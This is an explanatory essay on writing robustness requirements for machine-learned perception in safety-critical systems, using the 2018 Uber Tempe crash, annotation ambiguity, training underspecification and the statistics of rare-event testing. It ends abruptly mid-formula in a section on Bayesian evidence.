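# Specifying Robustness Requirements for Machine-Learned Perception in Safety-Critical Systems

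## Perception, hazards and requirements: the background

A machine that steers itself, such as a driverless car or an aircraft that lands by camera, needs a perception component, which turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 40 m ahead". Engineers today mostly train this component on examples instead of programming it. A requirement is a stated, checkable condition that the component must meet. Under a robustness requirement, the component's outputs must stay correct, or change in a stated way, when the input changes within a stated range, for instance when rain or frost degrades the picture. Learned components rarely come with such requirements. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US expert committee observed that conventional components have a written functional specification, whereas a learned component's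 specification is its set of training examples.

### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, with eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar (a laser distance sensor). It was driving itself at about 45 mph on a dry road under street lights, with one human operator at the wheel. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

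Radar picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 350 feet. That was early enough. NTSB calculated from braking tests that a driver who braked as hard as possible within the next 3.5 seconds would have stopped short of her. But the software's label for her kept changing, and its prediction of her path changed with it:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
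| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other by turns | along the next lane and standing still by turns |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

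The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal of objects of that kind, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever the label changed. After each relabelling, it therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. It never labelled her a pedestrian, which NTSB attributed to where she crossed, since the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The correct label would have helped only partly, because the software did not assign people away from crosswalks the goal of crossing, though it could extrapolate a crossing path from the speed of someone it had continuously labelled a pedestrian.

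The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, because the company was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent a collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent this one, so the system sounded an alert and started a plan to slow the car gently. The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She touched the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of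 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

An accident like this can come from a missing requirement, a requirement that the component failed to meet, or a fault elsewhere in the system. Each cause needs a different remedy.

Uber's system in the Tempe crash lacked at least two requirements: to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks, and to keep an object's history when its label changed. Uber already knew that people crossed midblock. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing this way, and their training covered the situation. Uber added both requirements after the crash. In its own simulation, the September 2018 software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation compared whole software versions, so it cannot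 show how much the two additions contributed.

The wrong labels are harder to classify, because a record of them alone doesn't show whether the component violated a requirement or nobody had written one. If Uber had required the component to recognise, for example, a person pushing a bicycle at night from 80 metres away, then the component violated that requirement and needed better training or better sensors. If nobody had set such a requirement, the first repair was to write one.

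Other parts of the system also failed. The operator was not watching the road, although her instructions required it, and the braking logic, which worked as Uber had designed it, contributed to the death. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) count the crash among the most notable failures of safety requirements. That description fits the software but is too narrow for the whole crash, because an attentive operator would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe, even with the same perception component.

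### How engineers train and score a perception component

The usual method is supervised training, which Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, break down into steps. A team collects images, and annotators draw a box around each pedestrian, car or sign and name what the box contains. The team splits the labelled images into a training set, a validation set and a test set. It chooses an architecture, which is the sequence of arithmetic operations that leads from an image to an answer, and a loss function, which compares the network's answer with the annotator's and returns a larger number the further apart they are. The operations contain adjustable numbers, the weights, and training consists of changing the weights little by little so that the average loss falls:

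average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training images, y₁ to yₙ are their labels, and f is the network with its current weights. The labels contain all the information about what counts as a pedestrian, and the concept has borderline cases. An implicit specification conveys a component's desired behaviour only through examples and their labels.

After training, the team measures the network's performance on the validation set, changes the architecture or the settings, and trains again. It evaluates the network on the test set once, when it plans no further changes. The test images have to stay out of training because a network can do well on images it was trained on and badly on new ones.

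A detector's answer is a box, so scoring needs a rule for when a box is right. The common rule divides the area that the detector's box shares with the annotator's box by the area that the two cover together. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, give the pass marks of two public benchmarks, 0.5 for Pascal VOC and 0.7 for KITTI. A box that passes is a true positive (TP). A box that matches no labelled object is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and a labelled object without a matching box is a false negative (FN), or miss. The standard scores follow:

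- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the component finds
- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), which is 1 minus recall
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the component's boxes that are right

On a test set with 1,000 pedestrians, a detector that finds 950 and also draws 190 boxes around lamp posts and shadows has a recall of 95%, a miss rate of 5% and a precision of 950/1,140, or 83%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, suits yes-or-no questions but misleads when one answer is rare. If one image in a hundred shows a pedestrian, a component that always answers "no pedestrian" misses every pedestrian but is still 99% accurate.

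Most detectors attach a confidence value to each box, and engineers choose the cut-off. A lower cut-off gives fewer misses and more false alarms. False alarms can also cause harm, and they were the reason for Uber's one-second delay.

Volk and colleagues object that the standard scores ignore how near an object is, how fast it is moving and how much harm a collision would do. They cite the Tempe crash, and argue that evaluation should have paid more attention to whether labels stay consistent over time. The crash supports their argument. A frame-by-frame test would count the system as succeeding almost from the start if it only had to detect some object where the woman was, but as failing to the end if it had to detect a pedestrian. Neither score would show that the system lost her direction of travel each time it changed her label. Test scores can be used to judge safety only after someone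 has decided which errors matter.

### From hazard to test

Safety engineers make that decision by starting from the harm and working back to the parts. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as failing to brake for a person. In the National Academies committee's sequence, engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, devise measures against them, and turn those measures into safety requirements for the system, its hardware and its software. They then design and build the system. Verification checks that the product meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification itself serves the safety purpose. Monitoring continues while the system is in use.

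In the Tempe case, the hazard could be stated as the car not braking for a person in its path. A system requirement might then be that the car stops for anyone crossing the road, at a crosswalk or away from one, at every permitted speed. The designers would divide this requirement among the brakes, the planning software and the perception component. The perception component might have to report people within a certain distance, with a miss rate below a certain figure, and keep a person's past positions when the label changes. The required distance and miss rate would depend on what the rest of the car can tolerate. The test would then include people crossing midblock, at night, with and without bicycles.

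A requirement can lose some of its intent at each step down from the system to its parts. Shahbeigi and Hawkins stress that a requirement on a part must preserve the intent of the requirement above it, and that engineers must not only document the link between the two but also explain why meeting the lower one is enough to meet the higher one. They examine two published methods. SACE covers a whole autonomous system in eight stages, from its operating context to its verification, and passes requirements down to the components in the fourth stage. AMLAS covers the learned component in six stages. Neither gives detailed guidance on how to word a requirement for a learned component or how to judge whether it is a good one.

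Requirements also need limits. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of place, weather, light and traffic conditions in which a system is meant to work. Uber's test cars could drive themselves only on routes the company had already mapped, at up to 45 mph, and not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. Uber set no limit on light, so the night-time collision happened inside the domain. An ODD that includes urban roads at night also includes the people who cross them, even if nobody has listed them, so defining the domain does not by itself produce the requirement.

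A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Under the draft of a global regulation on driverless vehicles, manufacturers use the safety case to show that they have defined their safety objectives, dealt with the hazards and validated the system for its intended scope, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A United Nations forum adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026 and kept the safety case central to it, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

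### Why nobody can check a neural network line by line

For conventional software, part of the evidence comes from reading the code. The aviation standard DO-178C is the strictest familiar example. Engineers refine each high-level requirement into low-level ones precise enough to code from without further information, and they record which code serves which requirement. In Aravantinos and Diehl's example, the record is simply a comment above a function, giving the requirement's number. Such records help engineers find code that serves no requirement, which may do something unwanted, and requirements without code, which somebody has usually forgotten to implement. If the tests for all the requirements leave some lines of code unexecuted, either the requirements have a gap or the code has an unintended function.

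These checks are less effective for neural networks. The code is a short routine of multiplications and additions, and a pedestrian detector differs from a runway detector mostly in its weights. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) consider it practically impossible to trace individual weights to individual functions. Measuring how much of the code the tests execute does not help either. In one case they cite, a single randomly chosen input executed all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, writing from within the aircraft industry, make the same point in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

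Aravantinos and Diehl give a reason to doubt that engineers could return to the old method even if better tools let them interpret a network's weights. If engineers could break "recognise a pedestrian" down into low-level requirements, they could program the function directly and would not need a network. They use networks for tasks where decades of such attempts have produced worse results. Aravantinos and Diehl replace the low-level requirements with the training data, the architecture and the training settings, which together suffice to generate the network. They add that nobody can expect such a component to pass 100% of its tests, so a requirement on it has to state how much error is acceptable.

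The National Academies committee found that current methods of mathematical proof cover only narrow kinds of input change and do not scale to large networks, so testing is the main form of verification for now.

Aviation regulators have responded by limiting what a network may do. DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues showed that a network can satisfy the existing rules at level D, because developers need not write low-level requirements at that level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US regulator has agreed on a way to certify one such network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. They also report that the European regulator will not at first accept learned components at levels A and B. A dedicated standard, ED-324, was still a draft in late 2026, with publication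 planned for 31 December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

The level D result depends on the high-level requirement, which training leaves intact. Engineers can write this requirement in ordinary language and test the finished component against it. For example, they can require a detector to find pedestrians in rain with a miss rate below a set figure, and check that it does without interpreting its weights.

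## What training data leave unspecified

Relying on training data without an explicit specification leaves gaps, even though a written requirement to find pedestrians in the rain can look redundant when the training set contains thousands of them. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) comes close to treating such requirements as redundant when it suggests using the data as detailed requirements for the component's behaviour, although it also asks for separate requirements on the model and on the data. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch call the lack of an explicit specification a virtue of neural networks, because it makes them suitable for problems that nobody can specify in detail.

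### What a dataset and a loss function fix

The implicit specification consists of the training examples and their labels, and the loss function scores a network against them. Together they require only that training pick, from the functions the architecture can express, one whose average loss on these examples is low. Testing adds a limited guarantee. If the test images are a random sample from the same source as the training images, a good test score is evidence that the network will do well on average on further images from that source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a contract about aggregate performance.

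Training data do not specify which errors are most harmful. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the loss on an image is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the network assigns "person" a probability of 0.1 for an image of a person, the loss is 2.3 (using natural logarithms) whether the remaining 0.9 went to "cyclist", for whom the car would also brake, or to "road", for which it would not. Abrecht and colleagues note that mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Safety engineers typically define risk as the frequency of a situation multiplied by the harm it causes. The data reflect the frequency at best, so someone has to account for the harm by weighting the loss or oversampling the dangerous cases. The weights come from an analysis of the vehicle and its surroundings.

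A condition that is absent from the data adds no terms to the average, so the network's behaviour in that condition has no effect on the loss. The absence is also ambiguous. A dataset without snow may come from a team that excluded snow from the ODD, or from one that only drove in summer. Electric scooters are missing from many detection datasets because nobody foresaw them, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector trained on such data to call their riders pedestrians. (How many examples a rare condition needs is a separate, statistical problem.)

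A label also gives the right answer without the reason. D'Amour and colleagues recall a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink improved the network's score because it reflected the doctors' judgement, but a new patient's lesion would not yet be marked. Similarly, if nearly all the pedestrians in a training set were on striped crossings, a detector could lower its loss by relying partly on the stripes, and would then be worse at finding people who cross elsewhere. The National Academies committee notes that engineers can design the data to break such a correlation if they anticipate it.

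The network also produces an output when an input is unlike any of the training examples. Most classifiers end in a softmax, which converts the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 across a fixed list of classes. Given an image of a fallen tree, a classifier whose only classes are car, pedestrian and cyclist still divides the total of 1 among those three. Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as probabilities of being right, since they are calculated as if the list were complete. A designer has to decide whether the car should slow down or drive on when it meets an unlisted object.

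### The definitions inside the labels

Labels depend on a definition of the class, and "pedestrian" has no agreed definition. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, 2019) uses it as the example of a hard-to-specify concept. *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian* (Barzamini, Shahzad, Rahimi and colleagues, 2021) explains that people recognise pedestrians by intuition but struggle to write down what they recognise. It quotes a sample requirement that the position of the "pedestrian" should be accurate within 0.5 m. The requirement gives an exact tolerance but doesn't specify whether someone riding, carrying or standing on a bicycle counts as a pedestrian.

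Dictionaries are not much help in specifying "pedestrian". The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) cites Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", and suggests writing "person" instead, to match what the engineers mean. Read literally, the dictionary definition would exclude a wheelchair user. Formal logic does not solve the problem either. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head, but observes that each of these is as unspecifiable as "pedestrian" itself, which it calls the grounding problem.

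Annotators still have to choose a label, so the team gives them a guide. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual rules. Someone who walks or stands is a pedestrian and someone who rides is a rider, so a person pushing a bicycle, like the woman in Tempe, is a pedestrian. A cyclist waiting at a traffic light fits neither rule well, so guides often add that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. But in some images the foot is out of sight. More rules would settle more cases, but never all of them, and annotators make mistakes when a guide is too long to remember.

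The one-foot rule makes labels more consistent, but it can also affect the vehicle's predictions. A waiting cyclist may soon move off at cycling speed, but software like Uber's, which predicted an object's path partly from its label, could predict walking speed instead. Annotators cannot tell whether the rule suits the planning software, because that depends on the car.

Barzamini and colleagues faced a similar choice with wheelchairs, which were missing from four of the five datasets of pedestrians and people that they examined. They added 608 images of people in wheelchairs to the training data of YOLO, a widely used detector, and had to decide whether to draw one box around the person and the chair or a box around each. With a single box, recall on 106 new images rose from 87% to 94%, and precision from 15% to 76%. Part of the gain may only reflect the new convention, because the original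 detector had probably learned to draw its box around the person alone. The convention still matters, because a car has to avoid the footrests as well as the person.

People also label the same data inconsistently over time. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) use the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of a class, which can make their labels inconsistent. Nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they matched their own earlier labels 81.7% of the time, and six of the nine changed their labels to a statistically significant degree (Amershi, 2016, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*). Web pages are probably harder to sort than street scenes, so this figure does not estimate the error rate in pedestrian labels. Labelling became more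 consistent when people could sort borderline cases into named groups, which amounts to writing down part of the definition.

Another response is to delete the doubtful cases. Schwirten and colleagues measured how doubtful a case is from annotators' answers to the question whether an object is a human being:

ambiguity = 1 − (share of definite answers) × 2 × |share of "yes" among definite answers − ½|

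If six of ten annotators answer yes, two answer no and two cannot tell, the ambiguity is 1 − 0.8 × 2 × |0.75 − 0.5| = 0.6. Unanimous answers give 0, and an even split gives 1. The researchers used a model to estimate how annotators would answer, removed every case at 0.65 or above from the training part of EuroCity Persons, a public dataset, and retrained a pedestrian detector. Its scores improved on most of the test subsets, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. But its recall fell slightly, most of all for heavily occluded people, because the removed cases included a disproportionate number of them. Whether fewer false alarms justify the lower recall depends on how important it is for the car to detect a person half hidden behind a parked van, which the dataset does not specify.

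### Equal test scores, different models

Even with perfect labels, training data would leave part of a network's behaviour undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave differently on data from other sources.

One of their examples is an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs fit the first weeks equally well. In the standard model, however, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with under 5%. Which pair a fitting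 program returns depends on its starting value. Similarly, when a neural network has more weights than training examples, different sets of weights can fit the training data equally well, and the set that training finds can depend on the initial weights.

For their main vision experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training images. They also took BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned 30 copies of it on ImageNet, varying only the seed and the starting weights of the fine-tuning.

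They then ran two stress tests. ImageNet-C contains the ordinary test photographs with artificial corruptions, here at the highest of its five levels. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points, in brackets:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
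| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 ResNet-50 copies, which differed only in their random seed, had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but the spread in their accuracy was about 20 times as large on pixelated images. A copy one standard deviation above the average classified 22.1% of the pixelated images correctly, compared with 17.3% for a copy one standard deviation below it. Accuracy on ordinary images did not predict accuracy on corrupted ones, as none of the correlations differed significantly from zero. Nor did accuracy on one type of corruption predict accuracy on another.

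The averages on ObjectNet varied much less, but the models made different mistakes. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of the ordinary images of the same classes.

These models name the object in a photograph rather than locate pedestrians, and no engineer would accept 20% accuracy from any seed. A medical experiment in the same study is closer to an engineer's situation. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the seed for fine-tuning. Their scores varied significantly more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. A carmaker that changes its camera supplier could face the same problem.

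Pipeline underspecification is a different fault from reliance on surgical ink. The ink predicted the label in the training data, so any network trained to get the best score would use it, whatever its seed. In the seed experiments, the training data gave no basis for preferring one copy over another, and how each behaved under stress depended on chance.

### What developers wrote down

Under-specification occurs when developers' written requirements omit one that safety needs, whereas pipeline underspecification concerns what training determines. Publications often conflate the two. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a summary of the larger paper, describes underspecification as the gap between the requirements that practitioners have in mind and those that the pipeline enforces. This description does not distinguish requirements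 that practitioners wrote down from those they only had in mind.

A formula from requirements engineering helps to distinguish under-specification from pipeline underspecification. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) write it as D, S ⊨ R in *From Failure to Alignment*. It means that if the assumptions D about the surroundings hold, a machine that behaves according to the specification S satisfies the requirements R. Under-specification is a gap in R, while pipeline underspecification is looseness in S, because a learned component acquires its behaviour in training and can behave differently after each training run.

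Suppose a team's requirements don't mention wheelchair users, its data contain none, and all 50 of its trained networks miss them equally often. For wheelchair users, this is under-specification without pipeline underspecification. Training with another seed won't help. Somebody has to notice the missing requirement, and the team then has to collect new images.

Now suppose another team has specified every safety requirement, including a miss rate below 2% in heavy rain, but trains and compares its 50 networks using only dry-weather images. Some of the networks meet the rain requirement and others don't. The requirements are complete, so this is pipeline underspecification without under-specification. Because the team has specified the 2% limit, it can test all 50 networks in heavy rain and keep one that passes.

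### Why data cannot replace requirements

The case for written requirements can now be set out as an argument:

1. A finite dataset and a loss function constrain a network's answers on the examples and, statistically, its average performance on images from the same source.
2. Many networks meet these constraints equally well, and some of them are unsafe in conditions that belong to the ODD.
3. Training picks one of these networks partly by factors that have nothing to do with safety, such as the random seed.
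4. A test set from the same source shares the gaps and the label definitions of the training set, so it cannot reliably separate the safe networks from the unsafe ones.
5. Separating them therefore takes a criterion from outside the dataset, which states the conditions, the errors that matter and how many of them are tolerable. Such a criterion is a requirement.

Many networks can fit the same data as a matter of mathematics, but the claim that some of them are unsafe within the ODD is empirical. That claim is hard to deny for city streets, but it could be false for a narrow task. For example, a few thousand images might cover nearly everything that a fixed camera above a conveyor belt will ever record.

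The claim about chance is more open to dispute. Architectures and training methods favour some solutions over others, and if they reliably favoured sensible ones, the seed would matter little. The ImageNet experiment is evidence that they do not, at least for severe corruptions.

Test images don't have to come from the same source as the training images, and good teams deliberately collect some at night, in snow and with wheelchair users. But a team that does this has already decided that these cases matter, so its test plan is effectively a set of requirements. Judging data quality also depends on requirements. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* counts the dataset as part of the specification and therefore requires it to be correct and complete, but nobody can check whether a dataset is complete by looking only at the dataset.

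Training data are still necessary, since nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that a full specification of a learned component is impractical. They recommend a partial specification, which sets conditions that correct behaviour must meet without fully defining it, but add that it is hard to tell when such a specification is sufficient.

### Whether larger datasets close the gap

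The most serious objection is that the problem is shrinking as datasets grow. The hundreds of millions of images used to pretrain a modern network include rain, wheelchairs, scooters and odd camera angles, and careful curation can fill many of the remaining gaps. As coverage grows, the networks that fit the data should behave more alike wherever a car is likely to drive. Written requirements would then be needed only while datasets are small.

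The BiT results support much of this. BiT classified 51.5% of the blurred images correctly, compared with 10.0% for ResNet-50, and was twice as accurate on ObjectNet. Its copies gave different answers on 25% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 51% for ResNet-50's. BiT is also a larger network trained on more data, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of size and data. But on images with altered contrast, the standard deviation across BiT's copies was 1.9 points, more than twice ResNet-50's and about 20 times BiT's own on ordinary images. This probably understates the variation, because all 30 copies shared one pretraining run.

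Those results date from 2020. Vision models have grown a great deal since then, so BiT's figures don't indicate how accurate or variable a 2026 model would be.

More recent evidence bears less directly on the objection. In a June 2026 study, Bennaceur and colleagues simulated a car that brakes when a trained detector reports a pedestrian. They searched for failures by varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The cases where the car did not brake properly included children who appeared small in the image, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. The system was deliberately simple, and a stronger detector might have handled all of these cases.

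They sorted the failures into those inside the intended ODD and those outside it, and took failures in extreme fog as a sign that they had not defined the ODD's limits clearly enough. A larger dataset might have prevented some of the failures, but they could not have learned from it whether the car was supposed to drive in that fog.

In 2025, the National Academies committee considered large pretrained models and expected them to help generate training data. It still put better tools for specifying data requirements first on its list of research gaps. This is expert judgement rather than measurement, but the committee knew what pretraining had achieved.

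Curation is the weakest part of the objection, because choosing which data to keep requires a criterion. When Schwirten and colleagues removed the ambiguous cases, most of the scores improved but half-hidden people became slightly harder to detect. Without a requirement, they could not tell whether the detector had become safer. A pretrained model also comes with someone else's definitions. The YOLO detector that Barzamini and colleagues used had learned the label "person" from a general collection of photographs, so they had to treat "person" and "pedestrian" as interchangeable.

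Better models could make much of this less pressing. If nearly every network from a pipeline found nearly every person in all weather, the choice of random seed would hardly matter, and a manufacturer could rely on fewer detailed requirements during training. The manufacturer would still have to show that the detector is good enough for a particular car, which requires knowing how far away the detector must find a person, in what weather, and how often it may fail.

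## Why rare events escape average test scores

A detector can fail every time in a rare condition with almost no effect on its average test score. If dense fog appears in 1 of every 10,000 images, a test set of 100,000 images has about ten foggy ones. Getting all ten wrong instead of right lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, for example from 95.00% to 94.99%. At 95% accuracy, the standard error on 100,000 images is about 0.07 points, so a drop this small can't be distinguished from chance variation.

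Training has the same weakness because it minimises an average. In a training set of the same size, ten of the 100,000 images are foggy. If the network gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1 on each of them, each has a loss of 2.3, and together they add 0.00023 to the average. Lowering the loss on every other image by 0.00023 would improve the average about as much as eliminating the loss on the foggy ones. Collecting ten times as many images from the same roads would yield about 100 foggy ones. The network might learn more about fog from them, but their share of the average would not change, so a failure in fog would be just as hard to detect from the average test score.

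A team that suspects fog causes missed detections can score the foggy images separately, but ten images are too few. A detector that misses one in four pedestrians in fog would still find all ten about 6% of the time, so a perfect score rules out only very bad detectors.

### How much failure-free evidence a claim needs

Suppose that a component fails with probability r in each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of passing n trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Before claiming that the true rate is below r, a tester wants n to be so large that a component with a rate of r or worse would pass at most 5% of the time:

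(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

The approximation holds for small r, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − r) is about −r. Statisticians call the result 95% confidence. The probability that the rate is below r also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test, so 95% confidence does not mean that this probability is 95%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, a single failure during the test raises the 3 to 4.7.

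To support a claim of a miss rate below 1 in 100,000, a detector has to find the pedestrian in 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. If the claim concerns pedestrians in dense fog, and fog appears in 1 of every 10,000 pedestrian images, a team that collects images at random needs 3 billion pedestrian images to get 300,000 with fog.

The best-known application of the rule is to road deaths. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

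That is the cheapest claim. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until it had been in crashes that killed about 96 people. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to show that cars are safer than human drivers, assuming that they really are 20% safer and allowing a one-in-five chance that the test fails to show it:

| Outcome, with US rate per 100 million miles | No failures, rate no worse than human | Rate known to within 20% | Shown to be safer, if truly 20% safer |
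|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09) | 275 million miles | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries (77) | 3.9 million miles | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes (190) | 1.6 million miles | 51 million | 65 million |

Even these figures are somewhat low, because they are calculated as if the fatality rate for human drivers were fixed and known. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer.

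Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …?*, calculate how many labelled images the rule would require. Their lowest estimate starts from one death caused by a human driver per 250 million km in Germany. At one image every ten metres, that distance gives 25 billion images, which the rule multiplies by three. They also require the car to be ten times safer than a human driver and allow perception errors to account for only half of the remaining risk, which raises the total to 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the tenfold improvement and the one-half share without much justification. Without these two factors, the total would still be 75 billion images.

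### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the test, but developers change their software all the time. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Control* that any change to the code invalidates the mileage collected before it. This matters in practice for learned components because retraining a network with only a different random seed can alter its behavior under stress without changing its average score. If someone died during testing, the developer would have to fix the cause, and the fix would also invalidate the earlier miles. Most updates probably make a car safer, but the rule does not take this into account.

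The trials also have to be independent. Consecutive video frames show almost the same scene, so 300,000 frames of a few dozen pedestrians amount to far fewer than 300,000 independent trials. Cars that run the same software share its faults, so a single event, such as a power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights, can expose the same fault in hundreds of cars in one evening.

A long tail of different rare events causes a subtler difficulty. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that the situations a driverless car has not been trained for are individually very unlikely, but so numerous that their combined risk matters. Many involve only ordinary objects. A stop sign on a fixed post means stop and then go, even if a pedestrian is leaning on the post, whereas a stop sign on a pole held by a road worker means wait until the worker turns it round. Any decent training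 set includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include this combination. Some gaps come from how a team collected its data. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it in rain or near roadworks.

When risk is spread over a long tail of rare situations, fixing failures as they occur reduces it slowly. Suppose a car fails fatally in only one kind of situation, which arises once per 100 million miles. Fixing that failure after the first death eliminates the risk. If there are instead 1,000 kinds of fatal situation, each arising once per 100 billion miles, the total risk is the same. But after a billion miles and about ten deaths, the developer has fixed about ten kinds, and the risk has fallen by about 1%.

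The 3/r rule still gives the right distance in the second case if the test miles resemble future miles, but they may not. A new city brings its own long tail of rare events, and so does a new trend in scooters. The repair may also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 report that a school district tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, train its cars to stop for school buses. He expects no solution to the long tail in the foreseeable future, but that is a judgement. How heavy the tail is remains an empirical question, and driverless fleets are now providing evidence on it.

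### Counting evidence from before the road test

The rule assumes no knowledge of the car from before the road test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) takes earlier evidence into account through conservative Bayesian inference. A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. A full prior is hard to justify, so the assessor supplies little more than one number, θ, the probability that the car already meets its engineering goal ε. The method then uses the prior consistent with θ that gives the least favourable answer.

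For a test without deaths, the least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly on the goal and the rest just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The distance needed to be 95% sure that the death rate is no higher than p is then approximately

n ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

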